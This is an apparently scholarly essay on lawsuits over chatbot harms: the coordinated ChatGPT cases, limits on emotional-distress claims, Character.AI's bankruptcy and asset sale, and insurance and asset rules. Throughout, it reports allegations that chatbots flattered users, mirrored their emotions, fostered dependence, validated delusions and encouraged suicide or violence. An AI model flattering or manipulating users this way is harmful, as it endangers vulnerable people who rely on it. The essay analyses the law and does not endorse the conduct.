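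Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and the lawyers asked California's courts to handle all eight together. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in February 2026, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son. The order paused the cases until a new judge took over and did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

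All eight original complaints concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards. Each claims strict product liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn, and adds a claim under California's unfair competition law. Four of the five death cases also allege that OpenAI broke the state's law against aiding suicide, and one alleges manslaughter, on the theory that breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence.

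The lawyers blame five features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, pressure to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships." The same list would work equally well in a lawsuit about isolation alone, but these complaints allege that dependence led to a death or a delusional disorder.

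Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, and that the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. There was no reported trial date.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of his mother, Adams, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her. Soelberg's own estate then brought a federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot told him he was sane and that enemies were trying to assassinate him.

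OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss *Lyons* because the state case covered much the same ground. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). He ruled on which courts should hear the dispute and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, but his reasoning bears on causation. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he thought that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the killing was not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the suicide. Two estates can therefore sue over the same conversations and get different answers about causation.

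### Product, service or speech

If ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims fail, but the negligence claims can survive. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. According to National Law Review, a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each challenged feature was a product. This feature-by-feature approach suits chatbot plaintiffs best, because they object to particular features, such as memory, or to the lack of parental controls.

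Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is a strong defence for sites that host users' posts but fits chatbots badly, because the company's own model writes the replies. A defendant could still argue that the model only rearranges text written by others or was echoing the user. Meta raised Section 230 again shortly before the Los Angeles social media trial, but the judge refused to reopen earlier rulings that had let claims about design features go ahead.

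The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle for relational claims than for claims about suicide. A family can argue that no one has a right to coach a child to die, whereas affection is lawful speech that many adults want to hear. A court that ordered a company to pay because its chatbot was too loving would come close to penalising what the chatbot said. Claims about memory, notifications or pleas not to log off are safer to the extent that they target how the product works, although the pleas are also speech. OpenAI is raising the same defence in a federal court in Florida, where a widow is suing it over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). It also says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

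### The terms of use

Chatbot companies' terms often require users to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The US Supreme Court upheld such bans on group claims in 2011. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration over harm to her son, citing terms he had accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100.

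Arbitration clauses are weakest against the plaintiffs so far. A minor can usually cancel a contract. In California, an arbitration clause that the deceased accepted generally doesn't bind relatives who bring their own wrongful death claim. But most people with purely relational harms are living adults who accepted the clause, so it binds them.

Some clauses fail because the company presented them badly. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against xAI to Texas because the sign-up and chat screens of its chatbot, Grok, didn't draw enough attention to the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The next month Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over an alleged scheme to restrict OpenAI's choice of cloud provider, Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*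 reports. Neither suit concerned an injury, and a company can fix a badly placed notice with a pop-up window.

### Distress without physical injury

American courts readily compensate distress that accompanies a physical injury, but they restrict claims for distress alone. One such claim is intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, and severe distress. Judge Conway dismissed this claim in *Garcia*, even though a child had died.

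Negligence is the other route, and the rules vary by state. Florida generally requires a physical impact or a physical illness brought on by the distress. Some states require the plaintiff to have been in danger of bodily injury. In California, a plaintiff to whom the company owed a duty can recover for distress alone if it is serious, meaning that an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with it. A psychotic episode easily meets that standard, but seeing friends one evening a month less than before does not, because the person is still coping and often hasn't noticed the change.

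The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, offers one opening for claims over companion chatbots. It would allow recovery for carelessly caused emotional harm in certain kinds of relationship where carelessness is especially likely to cause such harm. The classic examples are a funeral home that mishandles a body and a telegraph company that wrongly reports a death. There is a fair case for adding companies that sell emotional intimacy, but that would be a new step, and the harm would still have to be serious.

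Most states have abolished suits for "alienation of affections," in which a deserted spouse could sue the person who had lured the other spouse away. Juries in those suits had to decide why a relationship had failed and what it had been worth. They would face much the same questions if someone claimed that a chatbot had drawn a person away from friends.

### Treating dependence as a design defect

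The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues that designing a product to make users dependent should count as a defect in its own right. Dependence can be profitable because users who can't stop keep paying, so a company may have no commercial reason to remove the feature, even if the alternative is cheap. Most other defects come from oversight or cost-cutting, and a manufacturer would gladly fix them if the fix were free.

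The argument fits both of the usual tests for a design defect. Some courts look at what ordinary users expect, and they probably don't expect a companion to be built to make leaving hard. Other courts compare the design with a safer one. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports plaintiffs on this test, because the versions that avoided building a relationship were just as helpful and left users' health no worse. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

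Companies have several defences besides service and speech, including that nobody programs a chatbot's sentences. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how little developers know about why a model chooses one word over another, and suggests that the usual search for a safer design may not work for such a system. This defence seems weak to me for warmth and flattery in particular, because a company can choose between two versions of a chatbot without predicting each sentence. Kirk and colleagues turned relationship-seeking up and down, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

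A better answer is that people are buying warmth. People also want to go back to a good friend, so a court would need some way to tell an AI companion that people enjoy from one designed to trap them. Internal documents could settle this in some cases. A company would struggle to defend itself if it had rewarded its model for longer sessions after its own staff had warned about dependence, but it would have a reasonable defence if it had tested for dependence and found little.

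Even a complete victory on this point would not help most relational claims. Product liability compensates people for injuries that defects cause, and a user whose only loss is friendship would still have to overcome the limits on claims for emotional harm. Gordon-Tapiero's argument would most help people who became ill, because they could challenge the features that kept them talking as well as the worst messages.

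### What the plaintiffs say happened to them

Court papers and news reports describe the main injury in at least 20 private suits against Character.AI or OpenAI. They divide as follows.

| Main injury alleged | Suits |
|---|---|
| Suicide of the user | 9 |
| Violence, or a plan for violence, against someone else | 3 |
| Delusions or psychosis, without a death | 6 |
| Physical illness after medical advice | 1 |
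| Other psychological harm | 1 |

The nine people who died by suicide include Garcia's son, the five in the original California petition, and Soelberg. The other two are Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and a Canadian woman whose mother sued in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. At least four were under 18.

The violent cases are the killing of Adams, the Florida State shooting and an alleged plan by a North Carolina woman to murder her husband, which Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes. The group with delusions includes three of the original California plaintiffs and two people whose suits Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Those two say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The group also includes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged a suicide attempt, as Law360's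 *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports.

Of the 20 suits, 18 involve death, violence or psychosis. One exception is a suit by a Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His injury is physical and has little to do with attachment.

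Paul Hebert's suit is the other exception and the closest to a purely relational claim. Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective and wrote a book on dependency, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over psychological harm between March and August 2025. The complaint describes an "iatrogenic spiral," a term borrowed from medicine for harm that a treatment causes or worsens. Still, the case isn't purely relational. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that it centres on a domestic lockdown, during which ChatGPT allegedly gave Hebert instructions while he had a gun, and on four written suicide notifications that OpenAI allegedly ignored.

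The 20 suits are not a random sample. By December the coordinated proceeding alone included 33 suits, and reporters are more likely to write about a death than about a lost friendship. But lawyers appear to have the same preference when they choose cases. Hebert says he spent months approaching firms that represent other plaintiffs in the proceeding, but none took his case, so he filed it himself.

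The lawyers' costs can explain this. The petition for the first eight cases estimated that preparing them for trial would require deposing at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared evidence about ChatGPT's design costs $3 million and the evidence about each plaintiff costs $100,000. A lawyer who takes 40% of any award and has an even chance of winning would need an award of $15.5 million to break even on a single case. If 33 cases split the shared cost, the break-even award falls to about $950,000, which a wrongful death claim could well reach. A $10,000 claim for lost companionship would bring the lawyer an expected $2,000, while the plaintiff's own evidence would still cost $100,000. Coordination therefore makes death cases much easier to bring but barely helps relational ones.

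### Class actions

A class action could spread those costs over many users. Two proposed classes have recently sued OpenAI, both over data. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that one suit, filed in September 2026, alleges that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent. The other, filed in October, concerns the collection of children's data.

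Privacy claims are well suited to class actions because the company did the same thing to everyone. Federal courts generally certify a class seeking money only if the common questions outweigh the individual ones. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class of people exposed to asbestos, in part because their exposures, illnesses and histories differed so much. Users who drifted away from their friends differ at least as much, and their harm leaves no distinctive physical sign like the lung scarring that asbestos causes.

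Lawyers could instead seek refunds for subscribers, arguing that people paid for a healthy companion and got a habit-forming one. Every subscriber's loss would then be some part of the same monthly fee, which makes a class much easier to certify. But refunds would depend on the subscription price rather than the harm, so heavy users of a free app would get nothing. A clause requiring individual arbitration would also block the suit, unless the company's terms are defective.

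### State lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, share lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and British Columbia sued in September.

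The harms the states describe are again mostly physical or likely to become physical: suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of delusions. The states cite dependence as evidence of manipulation, alleging that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that ChatGPT does all this while "pretending to be their fake friend." OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that policy should cover every AI company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

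State suits avoid several obstacles that stop private ones. They generally need no injured plaintiff or proof of serious distress, and users' arbitration clauses don't bind the state. The eight states that sued OpenAI over allegedly misleading safety claims are home to about 24 million people, or 7% of Americans, and adding Florida roughly doubles the population covered. Settlements can also be large. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

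However, the penalty for deception isn't proportional to the harm. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be trivial or ruinous depending on whether a court counts each advertisement, each user or each conversation. A company can also end the deception by no longer promising that its chatbot is safe, without making it any safer. States can ask courts to order changes to the product, which would do more about relational harm than a fine, but such an order works much like a design mandate written by a judge.

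### Estimating q

For relational harm, the record implies that q is very close to zero. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. If OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment holds for Americans, that is about 100,000 people. If only one in 100 of them suffers a loss worth compensating, that is about 1,000 people, one of whom, Hebert, has brought something like a relational claim. If that claim has an even chance of winning, q is 0.0005.

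Every step in that estimate is rough. OpenAI chose its own definition of attachment, and more people may sue as they come to understand what happened to them. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, q would be only 0.05. In the earlier chatbot example, liability did better than a uniform standard only when q was above about 0.41, and relying on courts to restrain the dangerous providers made sense only when q was above about 0.30.

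The figure for suicide is higher and much less certain. At the national rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, a group of 67.7 million people would have had nearly 16,000 suicides in the 20 months from April 2025. Nobody knows in how many of them a chatbot was a substantial cause. The following estimates assume that half of the 33 coordinated suits are about suicides and that each has an even chance of success. If a chatbot was a substantial cause of one suicide in 100, there were about 160 such deaths, families sued over roughly a tenth of them, and q is about 0.05. If it was one in 1,000, there were about 16 such deaths, nearly every family sued, and q is about 0.5. So q could be well below the break-even point or slightly above it.

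Payments for deaths could also discourage some relational harm, because the features challenged in the death cases may isolate other users too. How strong this effect is depends on the relative sizes of the two harms. The earlier hypothetical chatbot does £130 million of relational harm a year to a million users. If the same design also led to one death a year, for which the company always paid £10 million, the company would bear £10 million of a total of £140 million. Its incentive to change the design would be the same as if q were about 0.07 for all the harm, even though it paid for the death in full.

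## Can the companies pay for the harm?

A family that sues and wins can collect only what the company has, so a company that can't pay a judgment has too little reason to take care. For companion chatbots, this worry was mostly theoretical until late 2026, when Character.AI, which Garcia and other families had sued, went bankrupt.

### How limited assets change a company's choices

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that limited assets weaken a company's incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. In the earlier chatbot example, if every victim of a careless provider recovered damages under negligence, a provider would take full care once its assets passed about 37% of the harm. Below that level, it would save money by taking little care and risking bankruptcy.

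The economist Randolph Beard described a small effect in the other direction in 1990. If an accident would bankrupt the company anyway, any money not spent on safety would go to the victims, not the owners. With a 10% chance of an accident, each dollar spent on safety therefore costs the owners only about 90 cents on average, so they spend slightly more on it.

Limited assets also lead companies to enter businesses they should avoid. Suppose a start-up with $5 million can launch a companion app that would earn its owners $2 million and has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the app does more harm than good unless users gain at least $3 million beyond what they pay. But the owners can lose no more than their $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000, so they launch it. A company that could pay the full $100 million, and expected to have to if the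 harm occurred, would not launch the app.

Delay makes this worse, because a company can pay its profits out to shareholders before any claims arrive. Creditors can sometimes recover those payments, but generally only within a few years and if the company was insolvent or left itself with too little money to operate. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that companies' wish to avoid liability for hazards whose harm appears slowly, such as workplace carcinogens, had raised the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

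Money also left Character.AI early. According to press reports, Google paid about $2.7 billion in the August 2024 licensing deal, and investors sold their shares at a price valuing the company at about $2.5 billion. Garcia sued two months later. The bankruptcy came just over two years after the Google deal, too late to recover the payments under federal bankruptcy law, which has a two-year limit, though state law often allows four years. A claim would still be difficult, because the company kept operating for those two years.

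### Why Character.AI failed

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. This form of American bankruptcy lets a company keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a statement of its finances. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting of that statement. The 2026 costs are monthly averages over eight months.

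| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Character.ai's best month of revenue would not have covered its average monthly computing bill for 2026. Even if it had matched that revenue every month and had no legal costs, it would have lost about $4 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company admitted this to the court but also said that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy.

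But a company that loses money can survive for years if investors keep funding it, as several AI companies have shown. Lawsuits seem to have taken that option away from Character.AI. From August 2025, a bank approached about 28 potential buyers and partners and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great," according to a banker's declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). The banker was trying to persuade the judge to allow a short auction, and buyers who disliked the business may have used the lawsuits as a polite excuse. Still, the most likely explanation is that computing costs left the company dependent on new funding and legal trouble scared off the people who could have provided it.

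If so, the lawsuits cost the company far more than any damages it paid, which ought to worry other companies. But much of that cost fell on the wrong people. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that employees took over ownership after the founders left for Google. The people who made the early design decisions and the investors who backed them had already been able to cash out.

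### The sale

In 2025 the company discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to PYMNTS. The auction in December 2026 brought in far less. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims the company held. Disney had paid $7.5 million of that before the filing, Rijo reports. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bought the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration," according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million.

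Both deals need the court's approval, and the judge, Brendan Shannon, scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. In a free-and-clear sale, the buyer takes the assets without the seller's debts, and creditors must seek payment from the sale money instead. This protection raises prices, because few people would bid for an app if they might inherit a wrongful death case. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let the buyer of the airline TWA's assets take them free of employees' discrimination claims.

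That rule is especially hard on people whose harm appears late. In 2010 the same appeals court held that a claim can arise when a person is exposed to a product, even if the injury shows up after the bankruptcy. Someone who talked to a Character.AI companion in 2025 and recognises the damage in 2028 might therefore have only a claim against a company with no money left. They could argue that the bankruptcy gave them no fair notice, a question the court left to be decided case by case.

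The new owner, Smirks and Pangs, would be responsible for harm it causes after the sale, but it may not be able to pay for much of it. It was formed in November 2026 and is owned by a venture fund, Octave Fund I, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Its only known business is the app. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it disclose the name.

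State attorneys general tried to use the sale to impose safety rules. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, and told the court that a sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's standard contract for buyers included none of these conditions. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, which covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

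They won two concessions, both about data. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), and the company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts to the buyer. Nothing the company has announced would require the buyer to change how the chatbots talk to adults.

### What could be left for injured users

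Bankruptcy law sets the order in which creditors are paid. Lenders with collateral come first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself and some priority debts such as recent wages and taxes. Injured people normally rank after all of these, as general unsecured creditors, alongside suppliers and landlords. They each receive the same percentage of what they are owed. The company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors includes Pennsylvania and Kentucky, which have both sued it.

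The filing also automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. The bankruptcy court can estimate the value of an injury claim so that the bankruptcy can proceed, but the claimant generally keeps the right to have a trial court decide the final amount. States can keep enforcing their laws but can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. For example, after the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, a judge ordered California to drop its monetary claims in state court (Paul Weiss, 2026).

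Bot Mutiny reports that the opening filings did not address how Character.AI would treat the lawsuits. By early December there was no reported plan for dividing the sale money. There is also no public account of the company's liability insurance, which could matter most, because an insurance payout for an injury normally goes to the injured person and doesn't have to be shared with other creditors.

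The table gives a rough estimate of what users might get without insurance. If the court approves both deals, the company will receive about $37 million in new cash ($24.7 million from Smirks and Pangs and the remaining $12.5 million from Disney). It was losing $8–9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose $21–24 million between the filing and the planned closing on 31 December, although its costs have probably fallen since Disney took on most of the staff. Lawyers and bankers must also be paid before users. The table assumes that the company has no other cash and that all its other debts are unsecured. The table's figures are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise, and all except the $37 million are guesses.

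| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cash | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Costs paid first | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Left for unsecured creditors | 27 | 12 | 2 |
| Other unsecured debts | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Injury claims | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Payment per dollar owed | 45 cents | 12 cents | 1 cent |
| Payment on a $5 million death claim | $2.3 million | $600,000 | $57,000 |

If the buyer's non-cash payment includes taking over some of the company's debts, the other creditors would get a little more. The families who settled in January 2026 may already have their money, which would reduce total injury claims. But a user with a purely relational claim would be worst off, because a $10,000 claim would pay about $1,200 in the middle case, and only if the user had noticed the harm and filed before the court's deadline.

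Bankruptcy also undermines efforts to raise damages to make up for victims who never sue. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, punitive damages and penalties rank behind ordinary unsecured claims, so the extra amount is the first to go unpaid.

### Large providers, small apps and downloaded models

The largest providers can pay for the cases now in court. If all 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI ended in awards of $50 million each, the total would be $1.65 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Meta are richer than OpenAI.

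Companies might not be able to pay for large-scale relational harm if courts ever put a price on it. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot that lowered life satisfaction by a hundredth of a point did £130 of harm per user per year. For ChatGPT's 67.7 million weekly American users, that would be nearly £9 billion a year. There is no evidence that ChatGPT does that much harm, but the example shows that whether a company is judgment-proof depends on which harms the law counts.

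At the other extreme, some companion apps have only a handful of staff, and some of these apps are run from abroad. An American court can rule against a foreign company that ignores the lawsuit, but the plaintiff then has to find assets and persuade a court in another country to enforce the judgment. Design mandates face a similar problem, because they control a company with little money only if the government can stop it from operating. For an offshore app, the practical way to do that is probably through the app stores and payment companies it depends on.

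Starting such an app is also getting cheaper. Character.AI cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. A new company can do the same from the start, so it can have many users before it has many assets.

Some people avoid companies by downloading a model, giving it a personality and running it on their own computer. They have no subscription, no provider holds their logs, and they may have nobody to sue. The model's developer could argue that it supplied a general-purpose component and that the user built the companion. The EU's new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Strict rules or heavy liability for commercial companions could push some users towards these models, and the most attached users seem most likely to make the effort.

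### Compulsory insurance

Logue proposes making companies carry liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. The proposal depends on insurers being able to observe how careful a company is. If they can't, a fully insured company has little reason to be careful, and Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that the requirement can then do more harm than good.

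Evidence from other industries suggests that requiring companies to have funds or insurance for the harm they cause can reduce that harm. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of oil and gas producers in Texas left the industry almost immediately after the state made them post bonds or similar guarantees against environmental damage. They were mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply afterwards. Another study found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% in one state after it replaced a public compensation fund with private insurance, which charged riskier owners more.

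Insurers can inspect a fuel tank and know how often old ones leak, but they have no comparable record of how often companion chatbots isolate people. So far they have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an even wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

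Insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling specialist policies in 2025 for losses from chatbot errors, but these are meant for businesses whose AI tools perform badly, such as a customer-service bot that gives wrong answers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, but other people familiar with the policy said that figure was too high.

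Ordinary insurance policies are a poor fit for relational harm, even without an AI exclusion. They usually cover "bodily injury," which in many states doesn't include distress on its own, and only when an accident caused it. Delaware courts have ruled that Meta's insurers need not defend it in suits over social media addiction, because the plaintiffs allege deliberate design choices. Stronger evidence that a company meant its chatbot to be habit-forming therefore makes an insurer less likely to pay plaintiffs.

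A compulsory scheme would therefore have to specify what the policies must cover, including psychological harm from intended design features. Insurers might then refuse to sell them, which would amount to the ban that Logue warned of. The scheme could also be hardest on small companies that do little harm. An insurer that estimated a 1-in-200 chance each year of paying out $10 million would charge at least $50,000 a year. That could close an app that earns $40,000 a year and serves people with a rare illness.

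### Minimum assets

A minimum asset requirement bars a company from operating unless it holds a set sum. This avoids the problem of insurers who can't observe how careful a company is, because the company stands to lose its own money. But it also keeps out safe companies with few assets. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets offers a service worth a combined $3 million to its users and owners, with a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is only $200,000, far less than the service is worth, but a $20 million minimum would block it.

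A smaller reserve requirement that grew with the number of users would exclude fewer companies. It would also fit the risk, since a company can do more relational harm as it gains users. In 2024, such a rule might have kept some of Google's payment inside Character.AI. But the company would have been burning through at least $8 million a month by 2026, and a reserve helps victims only if the law stops a failing company from spending it.

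### Making parents, investors and licensees pay

Shareholders normally risk only what they invest. Courts can make a parent company or owner pay a subsidiary's debts, but usually only if the owner abused the corporate form, for example by draining the subsidiary's money or ignoring its legal separateness. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders personally liable for a share of the harm their companies do to third parties. Investors in risky start-ups would then demand more care. They might also sell their shares to owners abroad or to people with few assets to seize, and some would stop funding safe companies too.

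Lawyers suing Character.AI have taken a narrower route by also suing the people and companies they accuse of taking part in the conduct. The families behind Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* sued Google as well in September 2025, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. These claims depend on what each defendant did, so they don't require a court to ignore limited liability. Judge Conway accepted a version of this argument against Google and the founders in *Garcia*. A Character.AI bankruptcy wouldn't end such claims, because the Supreme Court ruled in the 2024 case over Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, that a bankruptcy plan can't release parties who aren't bankrupt from lawsuits without the claimants' consent.

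Extending liability further, to anyone who licenses a technology or lends to its maker, would have drawbacks. Disney's licence provides nearly half the cash from the Character.AI sale, and Disney would presumably have paid less, or nothing, if the lawsuits had come with it. The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that full lender liability can make accidents more frequent. A lender can't collect much from a company that an accident has bankrupted, so it charges more when no accident happens, which leaves the owners with less to gain from avoiding one. Pitchford found that partial liability works better. American banks faced this kind of liability in 1990, when a court suggested that lenders with influence over a polluter could be liable for cleaning up its waste. Congress narrowed the rule in 1996.

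Basing liability on control avoids much of this cost. A company that helps build a chatbot or directs its design can reduce the harm, but a bank that lends money or a studio that licenses finished technology usually can't. Control is often a matter of degree, though, and because of the Character.AI settlements, no court has decided how much control Google had.

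## Have lawsuits changed how chatbots are built?

Liability prevents harm only if the threat of paying leads companies to build their products differently. Character.AI and OpenAI, the defendants in most of the suits so far, have both changed their chatbots since 2024, sometimes within hours of a new suit. But regulators, legislators and reporters were pressing them in the same weeks, so the dates alone can't show which pressure mattered most.

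| Date | Product change | Nearby event in court | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Garcia sues the same day | First press reports of Setzer's death |
| August 2025 | OpenAI promises better handling of distress | The Raines sue the same day | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about child safety |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces age prediction | The Raine case is a few weeks old | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry; the Senate holds a hearing |
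| October 2025 | OpenAI reworks its replies to distressed users; Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Several suits are pending | California enacts a companion-chatbot law; two senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A California court coordinates 12 cases against OpenAI | State legislatures consider dozens of chatbot bills |
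| May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults name a contact to alert in a crisis | Hebert sues | Chatbot bills continue through the legislatures |

### What the companies said

On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

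This time the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." It did not mention the lawsuits or cite internal safety research in its announcement, according to Harrison Dupré in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*.

A company's silence about lawsuits when it announces a safety change is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't matter. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they may not keep out the company's statements about why it made the change. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a defendant to attribute the change to regulators.

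OpenAI came closer to acknowledging a suit. On 26 August 2025, hours after news broke that the Raines were suing, as The Peak noted, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company had planned to write about distressed users later, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

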